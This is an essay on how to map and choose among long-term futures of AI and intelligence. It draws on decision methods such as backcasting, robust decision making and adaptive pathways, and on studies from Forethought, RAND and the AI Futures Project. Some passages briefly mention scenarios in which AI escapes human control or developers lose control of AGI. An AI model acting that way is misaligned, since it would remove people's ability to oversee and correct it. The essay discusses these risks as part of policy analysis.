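| Most people live in virtual reality through brain implants, productive and blissful | Depends on who runs the system | Seek | Depends on whether people can leave |
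| Superintelligent AI does most economic work, and people pursue personal projects | Seek, if people can overrule the AI | Seek, if the AI does not suffer | Seek, if no one group controls the AI |
| A blissful, conscious AI spreads through the galaxy and turns planets into computers | Avoid | Seek | Avoid |
| The world bans brain augmentation and limits AI | Seek | Depends on how much welfare the ban forgoes | Avoid |
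| Some countries ban augmentation and others promote it, and the enhanced gain great power | Depends on whether the enhanced count as human | Depends on how they treat everyone else | Depends on whether they leave others free |

All three standards favour the future in which AI does most of the work, and no future is bad on all three. This is the opposite of what the claim predicts. But Faggella chose these futures as positive visions. He adds that each has "massive dystopian potential". A war that killed everyone and left no conscious machines would be bad on all three. The claim is therefore probably right about the worst futures, but governments are more likely to argue about cases like a worldwide ban on augmentation, which is good on one standard and bad on another.

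People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series published by Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that the present world is already deeply flawed according to many moral views, for different reasons. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists object to capitalism. Some of these groups would see as progress what another group would see as a disaster.

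A survey could test the claim properly by asking people in several countries to rate the same futures on a single scale and measuring how much they disagree about each. It would have to include moderately bad futures, because people would agree too easily about a list of extinctions. Even on extinction, agreement would not be unanimous. A researcher at a major AI company told a Vox reporter that it would be fine if humans did not survive, because AI trained on human writing would carry on something of the human spirit.

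Survey designers could ask about conditions as well as whole futures. The one future that all three standards favour depends on whether people can overrule the AI, whether it suffers and who controls it. Someone may have no opinion about life in 2150 but be quite sure that no company should own a mind that suffers.

### Steering without a final goal

People who disagree about which future they want can still agree to avoid losses they could never reverse. Extinction is the clearest example, and a dictatorship that nobody could remove would come close. Governments could, for instance, allow an experiment with brain implants in one country while delaying changes to the human genome that would spread to all later generations.

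Delay has value if people use the time to learn. Suppose a government must choose permanently between two policies, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and has no idea which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If ten years of research would raise its chance of choosing correctly to 80 per cent, waiting is worth 80, minus the losses from delay. The government should wait if those losses are below 30. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will estimate much higher losses than someone who doesn't, so the calculation still depends on disputed values and forecasts.

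Forethought recommends temporary institutions, and MacAskill cites Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. That is encouraging for a treaty on AI, though countries had far less reason to fear one another over a satellite network than they would over AI.

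In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses the word viatopia for a stage that society could reach on the way to one of the best possible futures, before anyone knows what that future looks like. A society at this stage is in a good position to choose its future. He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education without knowing what career to follow, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before choosing a direction.

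His list, which he calls provisional, starts with things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He then adds conditions for choosing well: many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

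MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at one ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopianism because past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. He thinks the piecemeal approach fails when many large problems arrive together, because people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser and safer. Viatopia doesn't settle that choice either. His list includes both abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe, and anyone trading one for the other still needs to know how much each is worth.

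Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised other doubts. One objected to the word "we", because most of humanity has never had a productive discussion about where it wants to go. Another asked whether there would be time for such a discussion before superintelligence arrives. A third suggested that society should keep its options open for ever, because a civilisation that settles on a grand vision might choose the wrong one.

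### Which good states can last?

Mathematics can make the idea of keeping good futures reachable more precise. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) presents a scheme developed for climate and environmental policy that applies to any system people can partly control. It compares humanity to the crew of a small boat on a river, where sunny stretches are desirable and dark ones are not. The boat drifts with the current unless the crew rows, and in some places the current is too strong to row against.

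The mathematical version starts with the set *X* of all states the system could be in, and a subset *X*⁺ of desirable ones. Each state has a default trajectory, which the system follows if nobody intervenes, and other trajectories that people can bring about through management. These define four larger sets:

- The shelters *S* are the largest open set inside *X*⁺ that the system never leaves by default.
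- The manageable region *M* is the largest open set inside *X*⁺ in which people can always keep the system by managing it. It contains *S*.
- Upstream *U* contains every state from which people can reach *S*.
- Downstream *D* contains every state from which people can reach *M* but not *S*.

An open set has no states on its edge, so a small enough disturbance cannot push the system out. Heitzig and colleagues require the routes between regions to survive small disturbances too. They then divide the states further, and the most useful regions for a scenario map are these:

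| Region | What is possible from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays desirable with no management |
| Glade | People can reach a shelter without leaving desirable states |
| Lake | People can stay in desirable states by managing the system, or reach a shelter by going through undesirable ones |
| Backwater | People can stay in desirable states only by managing the system, and can never reach a shelter |
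| Eddy | People can return to desirable states again and again, but cannot stay |
| Abyss | The system will end up in a trench whatever people do, though it may be in a desirable state now |
| Trench | People can never reach a desirable state |

The remaining states are upstream or downstream, but people there are either already in an undesirable period or must go through one to reach safety.

A simple model of the carbon cycle shows how this works. A fixed amount of carbon moves between the air, the oceans and the land. People remove carbon from the land, for example by clearing forests, at a rate of 0.5 by default, and management can lower it to 0.25. The system settles at a balance that depends on this rate, as long as some carbon remains on land. A state is desirable if the air and oceans do not hold too much carbon and the land holds enough.

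With the limits that Heitzig and colleagues chose, the default balance is desirable, so a shelter surrounds it and every other state is upstream. The managed balance leaves more carbon on land, which people may prefer, but it lies in a glade, so the system could go through an undesirable period if management stopped. People who prefer the managed balance must therefore choose between more carbon on land and the greater safety of the default balance.

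The result also depends on where people set the limits of "desirable", even if nothing in nature changes. If they required more carbon on land than the default balance provides, there would be no shelter. Depending on what management could achieve, people would either have to restrain themselves forever or be unable to avoid a permanently undesirable state.

This classification separates futures of intelligence that look equally good but need different amounts of effort to maintain. A world that limits AI by treaty may be pleasant, but it lasts only while inspectors keep working and governments keep renewing the treaty. If researchers could eventually make advanced AI safe without a treaty, the world might be in a glade. If doing so required a painful transition, the world would be in a lake, and people would have to choose between enforcing the treaty indefinitely and accepting a bad period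 for later safety. If researchers could never make advanced AI safe without a treaty, the world would be in a backwater. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail and can never stop because they have changed ecosystems irreversibly.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) extends the work to classifying states automatically. This requires equations for how the system changes, which nobody has for the politics of superintelligence. The scheme also takes the set of desirable states as given, so it can't settle a dispute between Faggella and someone who wants humans to stay in charge. Map-makers can still use the regions to ask whether each scenario would stay good without further effort and, if not, whether people could ever reach a state that would.

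### Is survival enough?

A threshold rule treats every future above the threshold as a success. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* that this could miss most of what matters, because humanity might survive and still achieve only a small part of what it could have. In his model, the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

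To illustrate, he sets *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, so the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing all the risk. In a reply on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill estimates the risk at a little lower than 20 per cent.

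The comparison between the two problems depends almost entirely on *F*. If surviving futures were on average 80 per cent as good as the best, solving either problem completely would gain the same 16 points. So MacAskill and Moorhouse have to explain why a comfortable future might be worth so little. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people are happy and free, nature has recovered, war has ended, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They argue that even this could fall far short of the best future if it is tiny compared with what humanity could have built in other star systems, or if its people are wrong about what makes a life go well.

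They suggest that the value of a future may be like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors are each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but the product of its scores is only 0.03. If the scores are independent and all values are equally likely, the average product is also about 0.03. On this model, one serious flaw is enough to remove nearly all of a future's value, even if its average score is fairly good.

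MacAskill and Moorhouse define these values through gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of the best and a 50 per cent chance of extinction. They admit that their conclusion then sounds strange, because it implies that people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that hoping for such a gamble does not make it right to take one on other people's behalf. Still, many readers will treat their horror at the gamble as evidence that the wonderful future is worth more than half as much as the best, and the argument does not easily show that they are wrong.

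It also assumes that any two futures can be compared, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks a world of monks and a world of artists are good in incomparable ways has no value of *F* to put into the formula. MacAskill considers the strongest objection a practical one, that nobody knows how easily people today can improve the long-run future. He therefore concludes only that work on improving it is roughly as important as work on survival.

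*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the practical objection by arguing that a space treaty signed now could be harmful if superintelligent AI would later have helped people write a better one. The post also objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife or mistreated digital minds across the universe. Giving humanity more power could do harm if it led to such a future. MacAskill says in the series that people should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but he suspects that creating good things deserves higher priority. The multiplication model would need negative values to help people compare preventing suffering with creating good things.

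Cosmos Institute objects to calculating the value of futures from outside. It draws on Karl Popper's argument that people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow, including what they will learn about good lives. This is a strong objection to ranking detailed visions of 2200, but MacAskill largely agrees with it, since he thinks committing to any particular vision now would be a great mistake. The objection is weaker against comparing broad classes of futures, and Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others.

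### Moral uncertainty and changing values

Map-makers who are unsure which standard is right could weight each by how likely they think it is to be correct. For example, the future in which a blissful AI spreads through the galaxy might score +100 on the welfare standard and −100 on the standard of keeping humans in charge. If someone gives the first standard 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent, the weighted total is 60 − 40 = +20, so the future is preferable. If losing human control scores −200 instead, the total is 60 − 80 = −20, so it is non-preferable. Neither standard contains a rule for converting its points into the other's, so the person who sets the scales can decide the result.

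A more cautious rule would mark a future as non-preferable if it is one to avoid under any standard with serious support. In the table above, this rules out the galactic AI and the worldwide ban on augmentation. The rule needs no common scale, but it gives every recognised group a veto, and sometimes no option would survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of settling other star systems, which some people would consider a catastrophe. Others would consider it a catastrophe to leave them empty, so both options would be non-preferable under this rule.

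Values will also change over the period the map covers. In 1826, 200 years ago, slavery was legal in the British colonies and much of the United States, and women could not vote in any country's national elections. A panel of respected statesmen that year might well have marked a future with equal votes for women as one to avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it often wasn't obvious at the time, even to the victims, that such arrangements were wrong. A map drawn now probably contains equally serious mistakes, and its makers can't tell which they are.

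Later generations will not necessarily know better than earlier ones. Many people in 1826 would have considered today's world decadent, and their descendants' disagreement doesn't by itself prove them wrong. Future people could even engineer themselves or their children to be content with whatever they have, so universal satisfaction in 2200 might show that the world is good, or only that somebody designed people to be satisfied. Map-makers therefore need to look at how values change. People who give up a belief after open argument provide better evidence that it was wrong than people whose AI advisers or brain implants steered them away from it.

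Map-makers can prepare for such changes by keeping the description of each future separate from its rating, and recording who rated it and by which standard. If people in 2080 conclude that digital minds can suffer, they can then find every scenario that earlier raters approved without considering those minds, and rate it again.

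## From map to decision: backcasting, robust policies and adaptive plans

To decide which laws to pass, a government that accepted every rating on a map of the future would still need to know which steps lead to the futures it prefers, which policies would work acceptably if a different future arrived, and which decisions could wait. Planners in energy, environmental policy and flood defence have developed methods for similar problems.

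### Backcasting from a wanted future

Backcasting means choosing a future and working backwards to the steps that would have to come before it. It grew out of energy studies in the 1970s. Electricity companies forecast that demand would keep rising and built power stations to match, which encouraged people to use more electricity and helped the forecasts come true. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins suggested starting instead from the energy system people wanted. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in 1982.

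In *Futures Under Glass* (1990), Robinson divides backcasting into six steps. Analysts decide the purpose of the exercise, then turn it into specific goals and limits with a date. They describe the present system and list the outside factors, such as population growth, that they will take as given. They then build a scenario that connects the present to the goal, and examine its social, economic and environmental effects. If the effects are unacceptable or no route exists, they revise the goal and try again.

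Suppose nations want to be able, by 2050, to shut down any AI system that endangers them all. With invented but plausible durations, the backcast might look like this:

- By 2045, they have to test the shutdown on working systems, which leaves five years to correct faults.
- By 2040, every large data centre has to contain chips that respond to a shutdown order.
- Data centres replace their chips about every five years, so every advanced chip sold from 2035 needs this feature.
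- Chip designers need three years' notice, so governments have to agree on a technical standard by 2032.
- Negotiations take three years, as they did for the Sustainable Development Goals, so they have to start by 2029.

A goal for 2050 therefore has its first deadline in 2029. The schedule also conflicts with some forecasts. If superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2035, the chips will come too late unless governments shorten one of the steps or delay superintelligence. Backcasting can't show whether they would agree to either.

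Backcasting also depends on people wanting the same future. Someone who thinks humans should stay in charge might welcome the shutdown system, someone who hopes for a worthy successor would see it as a threat, and a pluralist would ask who controls it. Each would work backward from a different goal and arrive at different steps.

Planners can run a separate backcast for each goal and look for early steps that several of the backcasts share. A register of advanced chips, for example, would help governments enforce a permanent ban, temporary limits or a shared shutdown system. People who want no controls at all would still object, with reason, because a register makes every later control easier.

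### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and look for futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how good they would be. They look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many futures even if it is best in none. They measure this by regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done there.

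Analysts first list the possible policies, the uncertainties they cannot control and the ways people might judge the result. They put these into a computer model and run each policy through hundreds or even millions of futures. When a policy looks promising, they have the computer search for futures in which its regret is high. They then redesign the policy to do better in those futures and search again.

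The test case was whether the world economy could grow throughout the 21st century without ruining the environment. The model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. Lempert and colleagues judged outcomes by four measures, which covered either the North or the whole world and gave different weight to the environment. They began with 16 fixed policies that would speed up the decline in pollution per unit of output by up to 4 percentage points a year. Each of the 16 failed badly on at least one measure across a wide range of futures, so they tried policies that adjust to events.

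| Policy | What governments do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slight Speed-Up | Make pollution per unit of output fall 1 point a year faster | The economy grows much faster than technology gets cleaner |
| Crash Effort | Make it fall 2 points faster in the North and 4 in the South | The problem would largely have solved itself |
| No Increase | Meet a pollution target by 2010, whatever the cost | Cleaner technology is very expensive in the South |
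| Safety Valve | Pursue the same target, but relax it if yearly costs exceed 1 per cent of GDP | Pollution causes epidemics and later governments do not respond |

Safety Valve did best overall. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures, but this doesn't make its chance of failure 2 per cent, because the computer had spread the futures evenly over the range of possibilities without regard to likelihood. Lempert and colleagues therefore asked how likely the failures would have to be before a government should choose something else. For each policy *j*, the expected regret is:

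Eⱼ = (2,227 × Sⱼ + φ × 51 × Fⱼ) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

Sⱼ is the policy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve succeeds, and Fⱼ is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails. The odds φ measure how many times more likely each of the 51 futures is than each of the others. Safety Valve beat its best rival until φ reached nearly 10. At exactly 10, the 51 failures would have a combined probability of 510 ÷ 2,737, or about 19 per cent. A government that trusted the model would therefore only need to decide whether the chance of such a failure was above or below roughly 19 per cent.

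Testing a policy against only a few scenarios can make it look more robust than it is. Lempert and colleagues also tried Slight Speed-Up in three futures modelled on Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions, the classes that the Great Transition Initiative uses. It did well in all three on every measure, and even turned Barbarization into a fairly pleasant future. Anyone who tested only those three scenarios would have called the policy robust, but slightly different assumptions about Barbarization made it fail.

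The researchers offered no advice on actual environmental policy. Their model left out education, for example, so they could not test whether better schools would help, and RAND staff stood in for the people whom such a policy would affect. The staff also suggested surprises, including one in which future generations live in virtual worlds and care about nothing that matters to people now, much as in one of Faggella's example futures. This surprise barely changed the regret of Safety Valve, but the researchers were still judging outcomes by present-day measures. A map of intelligence would need to include measures that those generations might choose.

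### Three policies in three futures

An invented example shows how the choice of decision rule can change which policy is chosen. A government can wait and see how AI develops, impose limits that expire unless it renews them, or ban advanced AI permanently. AI might progress slowly and do little harm, progress fast and prove dangerous, or progress fast and prove benign. The scores show how good the result of each policy would be in each case.

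| Policy | Slow and benign | Fast and dangerous | Fast and benign | Plain average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 85 | 10 | 100 | 65 | 60 |
| Renewable limits | 65 | 60 | 65 | 63.3 | 35 |
| Permanent ban | 50 | 70 | 20 | 46.7 | 80 |

The best scores in the three futures are 85, 70 and 100. Waiting has no regret in the two benign futures, but it scores 60 below the best policy in the dangerous one. Renewable limits have regrets of 20, 10 and 35, and the ban has regrets of 35, 0 and 80. Waiting therefore has the highest unweighted average score, while renewable limits have the smallest maximum regret.

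The plain average treats the three futures as equally likely. Suppose instead that the dangerous future has probability *p* and that the two benign ones share the rest equally. The expected scores are then:

- Wait: 10*p* + 92.5(1 − *p*)
- Renewable limits: 60*p* + 65(1 − *p*)
- Permanent ban: 70*p* + 35(1 − *p*)

Waiting is best when *p* is below about 35 per cent, renewable limits are best from there to 75 per cent, and the ban is best above that. Two officials who put *p* at 40 and 70 per cent therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose renewable limits.

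These results can change with how the government divides up the possible futures, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose it splits the dangerous future into one in which criminals misuse AI and another in which AI escapes human control, and gives both the same scores as before. The average for waiting falls to 51.3 and the average for limits falls only to 62.5, so limits now score higher.

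Splitting a future doesn't affect worst regret, but adding a policy can. Suppose a minister proposes subsidising an AI race, which would score 40, 0 and 130. The best score in the fast and benign future is now 130, so the worst regret of renewable limits rises to 65. Waiting, whose worst regret is still 60, replaces renewable limits as the recommended policy, even though the race itself has a worst regret of 70 and would not be chosen.

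The score of 10 also rests on an unstated moral judgement. If the dangerous future could include human extinction, someone might give waiting a score of −1,000 in that future. With every other score unchanged, renewable limits would then be better than waiting if the probability of the dangerous future exceeded about 2.5 per cent.

Finally, the calculation assumes that policy has no effect on which future arrives. If the danger is 30 per cent under either policy, waiting scores 67.8 and limits score 63.5. But if waiting raises the danger to 40 per cent and limits lower it to 20, waiting scores 59.5 and limits score 64. In their 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues ask for conditional forecasts, because a government can learn little from a forecast of a 20 per cent chance about whether its own actions would change that chance.

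### Planning with and without probabilities

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can be counter-productive and sometimes dangerous. This argument applies strongly to AI, where concerned and sceptical forecasters differ more than a hundredfold on the risk of catastrophe. A government that waited for them to agree might never act. It could instead ask both groups to look for the conditions under which a proposed treaty would fail, and they might agree on many of those.

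The argument against this approach is that nobody can really avoid probabilities. Lempert and colleagues discarded futures whose population figures they considered implausible, which in practice gave those futures a probability of zero. Ignoring probabilities can also lead to a policy with a much lower expected score. If the danger in the example has only a 5 per cent probability, waiting has an expected score of 88.4 and renewable limits have 64.8. A government that still chose limits because their worst regret is smaller would give up almost 24 points to guard against an unlikely event. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that people can justify almost any level of spending on AI safety by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

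The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the 2003 study also used probabilities after it had found the failures. That order seems right for a long-range map. Planners can first find the level of risk at which their decision would change, then ask whether the evidence puts the risk clearly above or below it. This works better for choosing between a few policies than for setting a budget, because an official dividing money among ten dangers still needs some idea of how likely each one is.

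### Plans that change course

The table treats each policy as a single choice, but a government with renewable limits can choose again. If it learned after ten years that AI was benign, it could lift the limits and gain much of what it would have gained by waiting. The scores of 65 leave out most of this advantage.

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and colleagues turned this idea into a planning method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners list the possible actions and work out each one's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objective. They then draw the possible sequences of actions, usually as a diagram resembling a metro map, with stations where a plan can switch lines. Some lines end early, and some choices rule out others.

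Suppose a sea wall can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. The wall will last 100 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, and about 42 years if it rises by 12. If a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build, the city has to decide within 70 years in the slow case and 12 in the fast one. Planners therefore have 12 years to find out which case is true.

London's flood defences show how this works over a century. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since 1982, almost 30 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, began planning for the rest of the century in 2002 and published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. It planned for a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. The plan starts with maintaining and raising existing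 defences. Later options include improving the barrier, building a new one downstream or, if the sea rises much further, building a permanent barrage with locks for ships.

In 2012 the Agency could postpone choosing among the expensive options. It recommended reserving land for them so that new buildings would not make them impossible, and it regularly checks whether its dates still hold. An update in 2023 brought forward the date for raising defences upriver of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and called for a decision on the barrier's future by about 2040, so that any replacement could be working by 2070.

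This is probably the best working model for a map that covers a century, but flood planners have several advantages that AI planners would lack. Londoners agree that they don't want the city to flood. Water levels are easy to measure and rise slowly, and a single agency can do much of the work.

The most serious difference is speed. Suppose governments control dangerous AI by inspecting large data centres. The inspections will stop working once developers can train such a system on equipment small enough to hide, which might require a thousandfold fall in the computing power needed. That would take about ten years if the requirement halves every year, but only five if it falls to a quarter every year. If governments need six years to negotiate a replacement, they could start as late as four years after inspections begin at the slower rate, but would have to start a year before inspections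 begin at the faster one.

An adaptive plan works only if the time between a clear warning and the point of failure is longer than the time needed to act. Where it is shorter, governments have to prepare in advance or act before they are sure. Whoever maintains the map has to work out which signs governments should watch and what should happen when one appears. Adaptive planning also assumes that a later government can change course, so it can't justify waiting if the next step could lead to a lock-in.

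### What recent AI studies recommend

Several recent studies base policy advice on AI scenarios or forecasts. The advice is often sensible, but none of the studies below tests it by scoring rival policies in the same large set of futures, as Lempert and colleagues did.

In the RAND paper *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures, which combine two ways of developing AGI, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries do, neither does, or development stops. They interviewed 26 experts and chose the futures by the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They conclude that American policymakers should maintain the country's lead in AI, strengthen alliances that share principles for governing AGI, and develop strong safety and alignment measures.

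American leadership features in several scenarios that turn out well for the United States, but this is weak support for it as a policy, because the same lead might also feature in the bad ones. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees the growing American lead as a threat to its survival and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. In "The AGI Coup", companies and states race to deploy AGI and lose control of it. American leadership may still be the right policy, but to show that, Pavel and colleagues would have to compare its effects in all eight futures. Their advice on safety follows more directly, because they find that if alignment is difficult, the risks are serious even when relations between states are good.

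*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, comes closer to a robust policy. It advises the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whichever course AGI takes, and on keeping as many options open as possible. The strategy is meant neither to win the AGI race nor to slow it down.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on when AGI arrives. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety rules belong in the second group because the case for them depends on AGI being close. Sarma and colleagues also base the timing of different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI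 systems can do, even before anyone deploys those systems, whereas help for workers can respond to job losses. But the benefit and retraining systems that provide this help must already exist, since new ones take years to set up.

Most of this follows from simple reasoning about costs and delays, so it doesn't need a scenario set to support it. Testing capacity would be useful in 2030 or 2050. But Sarma and colleagues also want support for AI research and infrastructure to continue whatever the timeline. In a fast and dangerous future, that support could bring the danger closer, so the policy isn't robust in the sense used here. They acknowledge that many of the recommended preparations will not be ready in time if the laboratory leaders who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 are right.

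The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit organisation that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios under the name AI Pathways. In "Tool AI", people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI from powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technologies that protect people and help them coordinate. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios after interviews and feedback from 26 contributors.

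The institute says it does not prescribe a preferred outcome, and its scenarios clarify what each path would require more than they show which is better. The Tool AI scenario does, however, report that nearly every expert interviewed preferred that kind of future, at least in the near term. A commenter who had surveyed an online forum replied that only one of 39 people there voted to ban AI agents. One of the scenario's creators answered that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave the option of building AGI later, and that they might have reacted differently to a permanent version. The interviews therefore support Tool AI more as a way to delay AGI than as a permanent outcome. They also give little idea of how to stop a company from turning its tools into agents, which would probably be profitable.

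### Plan A

The most detailed recommendation comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

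In this scenario, the United States and China first agree to control the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. This would cover an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use these systems, under close guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. In about 2040, once they are confident of success, they give AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.

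The plan includes reasons for not waiting much longer, which give the slowdown a rough schedule. Arms agreements tend to break down, as New START and the Iran nuclear deal did. China might use the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to build a dangerous system, which by the scenario's estimate would take more than a decade. And as technology improves, dangerous AI will need less equipment, until inspectors can no longer find it.

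The group writes such stories partly to test its own proposals. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many policies fail when someone tries to describe a plausible future in which they make the world better. This useful test would expose a treaty that depended on equipment nobody had time to build, but passing it shows only that a policy can work in at least one future. Lempert and colleagues asked the harder question of where a policy would fail. Slight Speed-Up did well in three of their futures but failed badly in many others.

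Plan A also makes success easier by assuming that the United States always chooses wisely, while other countries behave realistically and may try to cheat. That assumption is reasonable for describing what America should do, but it doesn't show that an American government should start the plan if a later one might abandon it halfway. By then the world could have large stocks of computing power that the agreement had kept away from risky research, and a government that withdrew could quickly redirect them to that research. A full test would include futures in which the United States withdraws in 2032, or in which the two governments use their inspection powers against their own citizens.

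Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised some of these problems. The scenario puts the chance that a secret Chinese project would win at less than 10 per cent and concludes that China would have no reason to try. One reader answered that China could gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the agreement would still slow America down. Another feared government monitoring of all computing as much as superintelligence. A third, commenting on the announcement, thought a government that took the danger seriously would take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

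In *Plan A*, a post on further research, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Alexander describes the plan as a minimum standard that rival proposals should have to beat. To find out whether they do, someone would have to test Plan A, a permanent ban and an unrestricted race against the same futures, including some in which the United States chooses badly.

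## Keeping the map current and deciding who maintains it

Renewable limits, flood plans and Plan A all depend on somebody noticing in time which future is arriving. Planners track this with signposts and triggers. A signpost is an observable sign of which scenario is unfolding, such as the share of AI research that machines do. A trigger is the level a signpost reaches when governments must review or change a plan.

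The people who maintain a map choose the signposts, set the triggers and keep measuring. When the measurements conflict with a scenario, the maintainers revise it, or retire it if no revision would make it believable, and record what they changed and why. Suppose a map shows an AI treaty by 2032, and in 2033 no treaty exists. Retiring that branch or moving the date to 2036 might be right, but without a record, nobody would know how many times the maintainers had already moved the date.

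Different parts of a map need different review schedules. Maintainers might check dated events every few months and conditional branches every year, but review the broad classes for the next century only once a decade. Reviews of London's flood plan can be years apart because the sea rises slowly. But in their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They want monitoring closer to that in quantitative finance, where traders follow many signals as they change.

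### Choosing signposts and triggers

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely to appear in some scenarios than in others. Suppose people put the chance of a fast AI future at 20 per cent. Seeing a signpost that would appear in 80 per cent of fast futures and 20 per cent of slow ones would raise that chance to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16), or 50 per cent. If the signpost would appear in 70 per cent of slow futures instead, seeing it would raise the chance only to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.56), or about 22 per cent.

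Sarma and colleagues suggest two example triggers for governments to revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. They also list five areas to watch: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic gains, spending on training, and abilities that matter for national security. Most of these relate to a question that forecasters dispute. For example, productivity statistics are evidence of how quickly a new capability changes the economy.

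However, they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them. The warning is fair, but a government that promises only to reconsider its policy can delay doing so indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is a trigger that forces a public review by a fixed date and leaves the response open. Automatic responses could still work for cheap, reversible steps such as hiring more inspectors.

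Both of RAND's example triggers need tighter definitions. The first doesn't specify whether AI must complete one long project or most of them, or how often it may fail. The second depends on how people count research. Suppose a laboratory's staff complete 50 tasks a month, then also have AI run 50 experiments a month that nobody had thought worth running before. AI now does half the tasks but has replaced none of the staff's work. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed people about their use of AI. It tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value, partly because extra tasks like these can inflate measures of speed.

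### How AI signposts age

CFG quantified its scenarios by the size of each year's largest training run. It put the 2024 figure at 4.6 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an estimate for xAI's Grok 3, and assumed growth of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, slowing later. At those rates, the largest run of 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in "Plateau" and 1.6 × 10²⁷ in the fastest scenario, so close that one year's measurement would hardly have distinguished the scenarios.

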